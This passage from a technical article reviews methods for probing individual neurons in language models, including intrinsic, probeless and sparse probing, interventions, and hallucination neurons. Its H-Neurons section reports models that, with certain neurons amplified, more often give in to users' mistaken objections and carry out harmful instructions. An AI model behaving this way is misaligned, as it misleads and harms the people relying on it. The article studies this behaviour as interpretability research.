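Activations are often not Gaussian, so a probe that assumes they are can underestimate how informative a neuron is. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText dimensions that clearly help to distinguish singular from plural in Portuguese but that their Gaussian probe did not favour. They found the pair only by fitting a mixture of a Gaussian and a heavier-tailed Cauchy instead.

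A poor fit also distorts the estimates of mutual information. Adding a dimension can never reduce the true mutual information, but their estimates began to fall after a certain number of dimensions. For each set of selected dimensions, they therefore report the highest estimate for any of its subsets. This is valid because every estimate is a lower bound, but it means the reported curve can never fall. If the curve flattens at 35 dimensions, either the remaining neurons add little information or the Gaussian no longer fits well.

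A later comparison suggests that poor fit is part of the reason. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, the Gaussian probe averaged 87% accuracy across 29 combinations of language and attribute when it used all 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT, while a linear probe averaged 95%. The hidden states evidently contain information that the Gaussian probe cannot use, so although this probe stops improving after 35 neurons, a better one might keep improving as more are added.

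### One set of weights for every subset

*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* replaces the Gaussians with a linear probe, which makes no assumption about how activations are distributed. Dalvi and colleagues' masking experiments showed that a linear probe trained on all neurons works badly when most of them are set to zero. The paper therefore trains the probe on randomly masked hidden states from the start, so that one set of weights works reasonably well for any subset of neurons.

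Formally, the probe treats the subset C as a hidden variable and averages over all its possible values:

p(v | h) = Σ_C p(v | h, C) p(C)

The prior p(C) gives every subset the same probability. With 768 neurons the sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so training maximises a lower bound instead. For any other distribution q(C) over subsets,

log Σ_C p(v, C | h) = log Σ_C q(C) · p(v, C | h)/q(C) ≥ E_q[log p(v, C | h)] + H(q)

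The first step multiplies and divides by q(C), which turns the sum into an average. The second uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. (The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.32, while the average of their logarithms, 0 and 2, is only 1.) The first term of the bound is larger when the probe is better at predicting the correct value from subsets drawn from q. The second, the entropy of q, is larger when q spreads its probability over many subsets. Each training step estimates the first term from five sampled subsets.

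In the simplest version, Poisson sampling, each neuron d has a learned weight w_d and enters the subset with probability w_d/(1 + w_d), independently of the others. A neuron with a weight of 3 is included three times out of four. Training raises the weights of neurons that help with prediction. This resembles dropout on the probe's inputs, but with a separate, learned rate for each neuron.

Poisson sampling gives little control over subset size. If every neuron had a weight of 1, a sample would contain 384 neurons on average and almost never fewer than 100, so the probe would not be trained on small subsets. Conditional Poisson sampling fixes this by first drawing a size at random and then a subset of that size, but it takes more computation.

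The comparison covered attributes in Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. The table shows the mean normalised mutual information for random subsets of BERT's neurons, with 100 subsets of each size below 768. The linear baseline is an elastic-net probe trained on all neurons.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
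| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1067.08 |

Both latent-variable probes beat the linear baseline at every number of neurons except 768, where the linear probe gets exactly the input it was trained on. The conditional version beat the linear probe in at least 98% of comparisons on random subsets. It beat the Gaussian probe in half of the comparisons with 10 neurons, 70% with 100 and nearly all with 250 or more.

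The Gaussian probe's numbers are so negative because it is overconfident. When a probe gives the correct value a probability of one in a million, that word alone adds about 20 bits to the loss, while the choice between singular and plural has an entropy of at most one bit. The value the Gaussian probe rates most probable is still usually correct. With 50 neurons it was right 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the conditional Poisson probe, and it stayed more accurate up to 250 neurons. But its probabilities matter for intrinsic probing because the greedy search chooses neurons by log-likelihood.

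When the greedy search chose the neurons, the Gaussian probe was slightly ahead for small sets of neurons, and the latent-variable probes were far ahead for larger ones. Because the linear baseline used the same search, the experiment compares probes as tools for the search and does not test Dalvi and colleagues' ranking by weights.

Sharing one set of weights between all subsets makes the probe perform worse than retraining it on each one. The two approaches were compared on random subsets for six of the 29 combinations. With 50 neurons, the retrained probe averaged 0.36 and the conditional Poisson probe 0.21; with 500, they averaged 0.79 and 0.77. The loss is thus greatest for small subsets, which are what matter in a search for 50 neurons. An equal loss for all subsets would not harm the search, but these averages do not show whether the loss is equal.

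### Do languages share neurons?

With a fast probe, researchers could compare the neurons selected in different languages. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) used the Poisson version to test whether multilingual models encode a category such as grammatical gender in the same neurons in, for example, Russian and Spanish. The study covered 43 languages, 14 categories and the last layers of three models: multilingual BERT and the base and large versions of XLM-R, a similar model trained on more text.

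For every category and language, Stańczak and colleagues selected 50 neurons and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. The average overlap was about 20%, or ten neurons, while two sets of 50 drawn at random from 768 would share about three. They used a permutation test to calculate how often random sets would overlap at least as much as each pair did. Among hundreds of comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at 5% or below. The table shows the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap for some of the categories.

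| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Stańczak and colleagues conclude that the models have a "cross-lingually entangled" representation of grammar. This is a fair description for number, but for most other categories, most language pairs show no significant overlap in neurons. Across all 14 categories, only about one pair in seven overlaps significantly in multilingual BERT. Overlap was generally lower for categories with many values. It was higher between languages of the same genus, such as the Baltic languages, and for languages with more training text.

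They also report that the large XLM-R shares fewer neurons across languages than the base version, and suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons because it lacks room for separate ones. The significance test results are more mixed, because the large model has fewer significant pairs in 11 categories but many more for number and part of speech, which together make up almost half of all comparisons.

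Both high and low overlap are hard to interpret. The test assumes that all neurons are equally likely to be chosen, but some may be useful to a linear probe whatever the property. Two languages could then share those neurons without encoding gender in the same way. Comparing the gender neurons of one language with the tense neurons of another would help to rule this out. Overlap may also be low between two languages that share an encoding, because if many different subsets carry the same information, the search may select different neurons in each.

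Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, tested whether overlap is related to how well a model transfers between languages. They measured overlap at several points in the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model that predicts the next token, for three sizes of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned each saved version on an English task and tested it in other languages. Across language pairs, the correlation between overlap and performance was between 0.53 and 0.72. But in two of the three sizes, overlap fell almost to zero at one point in training, and performance fell at the same point, including in English. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how good each saved version was overall.

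### Where information lies, and how much a probe memorises

These researchers limit the number of dimensions to learn where a model encodes a property, whereas Hewitt and Liang limited a probe's rank to keep it from memorising. Their choice of probes reflects this difference. A Gaussian probe on 50 neurons has 1,325 parameters for each value of the property, while a linear yes/no probe on the same neurons has 51. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* also tries MLPs in place of the linear probe and counts their higher scores as an improvement. With 50 random neurons, an MLP with one hidden layer reached a normalised information of 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the linear probe.

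Stańczak and colleagues dealt with memorisation through the data instead. They split the words by lemma, or dictionary form, so that "eat" and "ate" were either both in the training data or both in the test data. Memorising the labels of the training words would therefore not help a probe on the test words. Unlike a limit of 50 neurons, this works for a probe of any size, but it does not stop a probe from building the property out of simpler features that the training and test words share.

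## Good probes, good rankings and the neurons a model uses

Dalvi and colleagues judged their ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the same kind of probe that had produced it, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did the same with their Gaussian search. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to this practice for two reasons. First, the accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking, so a strong probe can do well on badly chosen neurons. Second, accuracy shows at most which neurons encode a property, and the model may not use those neurons.

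### A ranking without a probe

To separate the two factors, Antverg and Belinkov gave each probe the other's ranking, along with a third ranking that came from neither. This "probeless" ranking starts from the average hidden state q(z) of all words with value z, such as all past-tense verbs, and adds up the absolute differences between the averages:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

The sum over pairs of values gives each neuron one number, and the neuron with the highest number ranks first. In the earlier two-neuron example, the averages for the two tenses differ by 3 on x₁ and not at all on x₂, so x₁ ranks first, as it did in the greedy search.

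The probeless ranking needs no training, but it depends on scale. If all of a neuron's activations double, its r doubles too, although the neuron separates the values no better than before.

Antverg and Belinkov tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R on nine languages and 13 attributes at layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations for each model. A neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of a hidden state. For the linear ranking, they sorted neurons by their average absolute weight across labels. They dropped Dalvi and colleagues' merging procedure because they found that it gave every label the same number of places in the ranking, even if the label had few informative neurons.

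They used each of the three rankings in normal and reversed order and added a random order, for seven orders in all. For each order, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the first k neurons, with k up to 150.

### Strong probes on badly chosen neurons

With either probe, the normal order usually beat the random one, and the random order beat the reversed one. All three rankings therefore tend to put informative neurons first. In almost half of the combinations, every normal order beat every random order, even when the two were tested with different probes.

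In the other combinations, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. In one group, given enough neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even reversed order than the linear probe did with its own ranking. In another group, the activations fitted the Gaussian assumption so badly that the linear probe won with a random or reversed order. Comparing the two methods by accuracy alone would have credited the winning method's ranking with an advantage that came from its probe.

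Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage seems to come from memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity with every ranking. Most part-of-speech combinations favoured the Gaussian probe. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to function words whose labels are easy to memorise. But they had removed every label with fewer than 100 word types, a step that they report mostly eliminated function words, so this explanation may not account for the whole effect.

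The rankings are easier to compare when the probe is held fixed. For small sets of neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. For larger sets, its own ranking was better, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to the Gaussian search being greedy and to its assumption about how activations are distributed. The probeless ranking usually came third.

Whether languages appear to share neurons also depends on the ranking. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the probeless top 100 for number in Spanish and in French had 70 neurons in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian lists hardly overlapped across languages. The modest overlap that Stańczak and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their greedy search. In XLM-R, the probeless lists overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair, including pairs of different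 attributes. Antverg and Belinkov infer that some neurons encode several attributes, but neurons with unusually large activations would also rank high in every list.

### Encoded and used

Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and the next layer has a non-zero weight only on the second. Both then encode any property equally well, and no probe can show that the model uses only the second. Ravichander and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing accuracy for a property does not entail that the model uses it. Antverg and Belinkov cite other experiments that support the same conclusion, though none of them examined individual neurons.

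They tested whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons by changing them. They ran the model on a sentence up to the chosen layer, altered those neurons for every word that had the attribute, ran the remaining layers, and checked which word the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French.

Setting neurons to zero had little useful effect. Zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of multilingual BERT did not affect the output, nor did zeroing 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced punctuation or common words such as "and".

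Their second intervention shifted each selected neuron d towards its average for another value:

h_d ← h_d + α_d (q_d(z′) − q_d(z))

The factor α_d falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov chose the value 8 using separate development data. They counted a shift as successful if the model predicted the same dictionary word with a different value of the attribute. When they intervened on tense, for example, "makes" had to become "made", and "prepared" counted as a failure. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 probeless neurons succeeded for 37% of words and caused errors of any kind for 49%. Zeroing the same neurons succeeded for 0% and caused errors for 1%.

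The table gives percentage success rates in the last layer of multilingual BERT at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping. The number of changed neurons is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |
| English tense | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
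| Spanish tense | 31 (130) | 18 (70) | 33 (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |
| French number | 7 (110) | 11 (150) | 33 (120) |
| French tense | 14 (150) | 7 (110) | 15 (90) |
| French gender | 14 (170) | 6 (140) | 20 (60) |

Over all three layers, the probeless ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases and the linear ranking in the other five. The Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for small probes, never had the highest rate. The results were closer in XLM-R, where the probeless ranking was highest in 11 cases and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties.

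Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probeless ranking tends to select neurons the model uses. However, their intervention favours that ranking, because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages, and the probeless method ranks neurons by the size of that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other k neurons would move the hidden state as far. This larger shift could explain both the higher success rate and the larger number of unrelated errors that the probeless ranking caused. The Gaussian search largely ignores scale, so it may pick informative neurons whose values the intervention hardly changes. Comparing the rankings at equal total shift would show how much of the difference in their results remains.

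The test also covers only one kind of use. Antverg and Belinkov did not mask any words, so the model mainly had to reproduce a word it could already see. A successful shift shows that the later layers use those neurons to choose the form of that word, but not whether they use them for anything else, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

### Neurons that detect AI-written text

More recent studies use an L1 penalty to pick a few neurons and then intervene on them. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text. They used the hidden states of the marker that BERT places before every text, a total of 9,216 coordinates across all 12 layers. For each of six text generators, they fitted the L1 probe 15 times on different splits of the data and called a neuron stable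 if its weight was non-zero in at least 12 fits.

Between 45 and 62 neurons per generator were stable. New probes on these neurons alone reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes on all 9,216. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose neurons by how well each separates the two classes on its own. Only 5% to 19% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both, so the selection depends on the criterion.

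They then tried activation patching, which replaces some activations for one text with those for another. For each human-written text, they replaced the values of the 53 to 92 neurons selected in a given fit with values from an AI-written text of the same kind, such as another news article. This changed the classification by the probe on all neurons from human to AI for 1.1% to 8.2% of texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times as often as patching the same number of random neurons. Patching in the other direction changed 0.7% to 5.7% of classifications, 7 to 12 times the random rate. However, setting the selected neurons to their average values lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth. Blicharz and Grunwald therefore describe the signal as easy to add but hard to remove.

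They present these results as evidence of a causal role, but they patched stored activations and passed them straight to the classifier, so the altered values never went through BERT. Like Dalvi and colleagues' masking, the experiment shows only which neurons a trained probe relies on. We should expect neurons selected by one linear probe to matter more than random ones to another linear probe with the same labels. BERT has no output for whether a text is AI-written, so it is unclear what it would mean for BERT to use these neurons for detection.

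### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did intervene on the running model. They looked for MLP neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. For each of six language models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in all ten tries and 1,000 that it answered wrongly in all ten. The probe's input for each neuron was the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the MLP's output, divided by the length of the whole output and averaged over the words of the answer.

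After fitting a probe with an L1 penalty, they kept the neurons with positive weights, meaning those whose larger contributions indicate a false answer, and called them H-Neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. On new trivia questions, probes on the selected neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, while probes on equally many random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time. But on questions about invented things, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 43% of the time with the selected neurons and 51% with random ones.

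Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 as each model generated text. They measured how often it accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, gave in to a user's mistaken objection, or carried out a harmful instruction. All four behaviors generally became more frequent as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. They conclude that H-Neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of it.

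This is much better evidence of use than a flipped probe, because the model's own behaviour changed. But Gao and colleagues set the penalty strength to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's trivia score with the selected neurons suppressed. Because the selection depended partly on that trivia score, the experiment does not show what selecting on prediction alone would have found.

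In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated a modified version of the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma. With a fixed penalty, they selected between two and nine of 348,160 neurons. In Gemma, these neurons detected false answers with an AUC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on a set of web questions.

The probes still detected false answers, but their choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the probe had left out. Zou and Hastie warned that L1 keeps one feature from such a correlated group and drops the rest. An L2 probe ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its top choices. The probe trained on web questions also detected false biomedical answers with an AUC of 0.81, although the neurons selected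 for the two data sets did not overlap.

Cavus and colleagues also suppressed and doubled the selected neurons, and intervened on random neurons from the same layers for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
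| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They report that suppressing the selected neurons had a statistically significant effect, which suppressing random neurons did not reproduce. But their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons produced 1.4 of the 2.4 points of decline. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, twice as much as suppressing the selected neurons did. Effects this small are weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

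The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. If the neurons caused false answers, we might expect suppressing them to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues also kept neurons with negative weights, so they may have suppressed some that accompany correct answers. Another is that they counted refusals as wrong, in which case a model that guesses less often would score lower.

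### Tighter limits and causal use

Some evidence suggests that small sets of neurons are better targets for intervention. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments on multilingual BERT, success stopped rising once between 30 and 170 neurons had been changed, and changing more mainly added unrelated errors. Changing the bottom-ranked neurons had no effect on the output.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, show how much a few neurons can do when they are chosen for their effect on the output. They wanted models to perform tasks such as translating a word into French without any instructions or examples in the prompt. Their neurons are coordinates of the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For each neuron, they took the difference between its average activation with ten solved examples in the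 prompt and its average with none. The probeless ranking uses the same kind of difference, but they multiplied it by a gradient that estimates how strongly the correct answer's logit responds to that neuron. An algorithm started from the n neurons with the highest products, then adjusted the choice of neurons and the strength of each intervention.

Intervening on 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, raised average accuracy on new examples from between 1% and 28% to between 86% and 98%, depending on the model and the type of task. Intervening on 2,560 to 4,096 neurons raised it only slightly further, to between 89% and 99%. Because the test words were new, the training could not simply have stored the answers in 64 numbers, so the model must have supplied them. But the intervention strengths were fitted to produce the behaviour, so the result shows that these neurons can trigger the task.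 It does not show that the model relies on them when it reads examples in a prompt.

Other evidence suggests that limiting the number of neurons in a probe does little to favour those the model uses. Of the three rankings, the Gaussian one was the best for probes on small sets but the worst for interventions. A tighter limit also doesn't help with the two identical neurons. A 1-sparse probe has an even chance of picking the one the model uses, while a 2-sparse probe can include both. On average, half of the selected neurons are used in either case, but the 1-sparse probe may miss the used neuron altogether. Gao and colleagues avoided a very strong penalty because it could exclude relevant neurons.

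A criterion based on the output can still go wrong if it considers neurons one at a time. For English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2, Ernst and colleagues tested neurons from the 16 with the highest estimated effects and found that some lowered the correct answer's logit. With the initial estimates and a single strength for all neurons, 64 neurons gave only 53% to 74% accuracy. Much of the success of their small sets therefore came from repeatedly testing the neurons' joint effect on the model, and restricting a probe cannot replace that testing.

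## k-sparse probing, 2023: the method and the capacity it leaves

Antverg and Belinkov showed that a strong probe can score well on badly chosen neurons. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues responded to this problem with sparse probing, which restricts a linear probe to at most k neurons. An algorithm can sometimes prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that such a probe has too little capacity to memorise a task or construct its own representation of a concept. They are mostly right about memorising, at least for small k, but a probe needs only two neurons to construct a new concept.

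### A yes/no probe for each feature and layer

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on the same text in the same order. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and between 12,288 and 524,288 MLP neurons. The probes take these neurons as inputs.

The labels cover more than 100 features in ten collections. Some are properties of a single token, such as its part of speech or whether it contains a capital letter, and others are properties of a whole passage, such as the language of a speech or the programming language of a file. The labels also cover facts about people (such as whether a named person is an athlete), compound words such as "social security", and elements of LaTeX, the typesetting code used for many scientific papers. Each category becomes a set of yes/no questions, so "which language?" turns into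 "is it French?", "is it German?" and so on.

When the probe classifies a whole passage, its input is each neuron's average activation over all tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging weakens the result. A neuron that responds only to French nouns also has a higher average in French passages than in other passages, so the probe can't distinguish it from a neuron that responds to French in general.

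They score the probes on held-out data by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that the probe finds:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A probe that finds every true case but is wrong in half of its "yes" answers has an F1 of 0.67.

### Choosing the neurons

A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons and therefore about 5 × 10²⁶ groups of eight. Most selection methods avoid searching these groups by scoring each neuron and keeping the k highest-scoring ones. Gurnee and colleagues then fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons, whichever selection method they use.

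The simplest score is the mean difference, a neuron's average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones. For a yes/no feature, sorting neurons by the absolute value of this difference gives the probeless ranking. The F-statistic divides the variation between the two classes by the variation within them, so rescaling a neuron does not change its rank. Mutual information can also pick out a neuron that has medium values for positive examples and high or low values for negative ones, but a linear probe on that neuron alone has only one threshold and cannot fully use the pattern.

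The other methods consider neurons jointly. One trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty and ranks the neurons by absolute weight. Adaptive thresholding trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on them, and repeats until few are left. Retraining lets the weights adjust as neurons are dropped, and a single run yields a probe for each k it reaches. Optimal sparse probing searches over groups of neurons directly.

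The table gives the average F1 over all models and features, counting only the best layer for each, and the running time in seconds. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
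| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Computing the mean difference takes a fraction of a second, and the method is never more than 0.016 behind the best one. At k = 1, L1 weights do worse than every method except random neurons, but at k = 8 they do best. This makes sense because a weight in a large probe reflects what a neuron adds to the others. In the earlier two-neuron example, x₂ had the larger weight although it was useless alone. The choice of neurons matters less as k grows, since the best method's lead over random neurons falls from 0.26 to 0.15 between k = 1 and k = 8.

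However, to save time, Gurnee and colleagues narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference before applying the methods, and to the top 50 for optimal sparse probing. The 1,024 neurons are half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest. The methods may agree so closely partly because they share this filter. The filter would also tend to discard neurons like x₂, which help only by cancelling noise in another neuron.

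### What provable optimality covers

Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. For a group S of neurons, let c(S) be the lowest value that a probe on those neurons can reach for

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) + ‖w‖₂²/(2γ)

Here ℓ is the loss on example i, and γ sets the strength of an L2 penalty, which is stronger when γ is smaller. The aim is to find the group of at most k neurons with the lowest c.

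Bertsimas and colleagues show that c becomes a convex function if one allows neurons to be partly in a group. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so training a probe on one group S gives a lower bound for every other group T:

c(T) ≥ c(S) + Σⱼ gⱼ(tⱼ − sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is in S and 0 otherwise, and tⱼ is defined the same way for T. The slope gⱼ takes almost no extra work to compute and is never positive. It is strongly negative when the neuron's activations line up with the errors that the probe on S still makes.

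Suppose there are three neurons and k = 1. A probe on neuron 1 has a loss of 6, and the slopes are −2, −3 and −1. Replacing neuron 1 with neuron 2 gives a loss of at least 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, and replacing it with neuron 3 gives at least 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. That is above neuron 1's loss of 6, so the algorithm can skip neuron 3. If a probe on neuron 2 has a loss of 5.5, neuron 2 is provably optimal. With more neurons, the algorithm keeps training a probe on the group with the lowest bound, and each new probe adds another set of bounds, called "cutting planes". It stops when no remaining group has a bound below the best loss found.

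Such a proof answers the first of Antverg and Belinkov's two objections, that a probe's score mixes the quality of the probe with the quality of the neuron ranking. If no other group of k neurons has a lower loss, a poor choice of neurons cannot explain a poor score. The proof does not address their second objection, that the model may not use the neurons a probe selects.

The guarantee covers only the 50 neurons that pass the filter, and it applies to the training loss with a particular L2 penalty, which often has to be fairly strong for the algorithm to finish quickly. So the "optimal" single neuron can score 0.831 on held-out data while the mean difference scores 0.832. Gurnee and colleagues also stopped each search after 60 seconds, which often left the proof of optimality incomplete for larger k.

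Even a completed proof does not show that the chosen neurons are the right ones. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which 30 determined the label. With few examples, the algorithm hit its three-minute limit and picked many irrelevant variables, but with enough examples it finished in seconds and picked the correct ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of examples needed grows no faster than k log(d − k), where d is the number of variables. L1 also found the relevant variables eventually, but it kept adding irrelevant ones however much data it had.

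### The capacity that a search adds

Gurnee and colleagues write that sparse probes are "designed to be of minimum capacity". A probe on one neuron has one weight and a constant, but the choice of neuron also depends on the labels. Picking one of 8,192 neurons takes 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192), and picking ten takes about 108.

Being able to choose the neuron adds only limited capacity. A single neuron's activation puts n examples in order, and the probe can cut this order at any point and answer "yes" on either side, which gives at most 2n different labelings. All 8,192 neurons together give at most 16,384n. For 19 examples, that is at most 311,296 of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible labelings, so a 1-sparse probe cannot fit every labeling of 19 examples. A probe on one neuron chosen in advance already cannot fit every labeling of three. Doubling the size of the layer doubles this limit, which is enough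 for only about one more example.

Abramovich and Grinshtein (2017), in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression*, give general bounds. They use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of probes can label in every possible way when the points are suitably placed. For k-sparse linear probes without a constant term on d neurons, they prove that it lies between

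k log₂(2d/k) and 2k log₂(ed/k)

Here e is about 2.718. Capacity therefore grows roughly as k log(d/k). The VC dimension is only s + 1 when the probe has a constant term and its s neurons are fixed in advance, as *Conditional Sparse Linear Regression* (2016) notes. The table compares the two cases for a layer of 8,192 neurons.

| k | VC dimension, neurons fixed in advance | VC dimension, neurons chosen by search |
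|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 to 28 |
| 10 | 11 | 107 to 222 |
| 256 | 257 | 1,536 to 3,298 |

Searching for ten neurons thus raises the probe's capacity about tenfold or more, but leaves it far below the dense probe's 8,193. The capacity is no longer small at k = 256, where Gurnee and colleagues began their comparison of models of different sizes.

A search also inflates scores on the training data. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) measures this effect for ordinary regression in degrees of freedom, which are proportional to the expected gap between training error and error on new data. Regression on three variables chosen in advance has three degrees of freedom. In a simulation with 20 observations and ten candidate variables, picking the best subset used about nine degrees of freedom, although the subset had slightly fewer than three variables on average.

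L1-penalised regression differs in that, as Tibshirani explains, it has on average only as many degrees of freedom as the variables it keeps. The penalty shrinks the weights, which exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by searching for variables. When Gurnee and colleagues select neurons by L1 and then fit new weights, they presumably lose part of this offset.

### Lucky neurons and random labels

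Suppose 100 examples have random yes/no labels, and each of 8,192 independent neurons is "high" for half of the examples and "low" for the rest. On average, a neuron's split matches the labels on 50 examples, with a standard deviation of 5. The best-matching neuron is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. A probe can also reverse a neuron that matches unusually few labels, so it reaches an accuracy of about 70%. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is only half a percentage point, and the best neuron reaches about 52%.

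| Probe | Accuracy on 100 training examples | Accuracy on 10,000 training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest neuron | 70% | 52% | 50% |
| Equal vote of the ten luckiest | 87% | 54% | 50% |
| Dense probe | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The dense probe fits even 10,000 random labels. It cannot fit every possible labeling of that many examples, but a linear probe can fit nearly all labelings of a set up to about twice the size of its VC dimension.

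A 10-sparse probe could do better than an equal vote. If the activations take continuous values, a linear probe on ten given neurons can produce about 2⁴⁵ of the 2¹⁰⁰ labelings of 100 examples. There are about 2¹⁰⁸ groups of ten neurons, so on average about 2⁵³ of them can fit a random labeling perfectly. A perfect training score at k = 10 is therefore no evidence that the neurons encode the concept if there are only 100 examples, though a perfect fit by chance is virtually impossible with 10,000.

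*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) calculates the effect of this kind of luck in regression. Let R be the correlation between the response and the best combination of s variables out of p, none of them related to the response. If the variables are uncorrelated and the number of examples, n, is large enough, nR² is distributed like the sum of the s largest of p squared standard normal variables. For one neuron out of 8,192, this sum is typically about 15.5, so R is about 0.39 with 100 examples, which again corresponds to an accuracy of 70%. Real neurons are correlated, but in the paper's simulations, strong correlations among half of the variables did not change the result much.

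The claim about memorising therefore holds when a probe uses a few neurons and thousands of examples. For most of the facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues had 5,000 or 6,000 text snippets, too many for a single neuron to score far above chance by luck.

But the examples must be different from one another. Suppose a control task gives each word a random label, and a text consists of 100 equally common words, each of which always produces the same activations. However long the text is, the search has only 100 labels to fit. A neuron that is right about 70 of the words is also right about 70% of a held-out text, because the same words recur there. Gurnee and colleagues reduced this problem in their data on people by allowing each name to occur at most three times. Splitting the data by name, as Stańczak and colleagues split theirs by lemma, would remove it.

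### Red triangles and politicians

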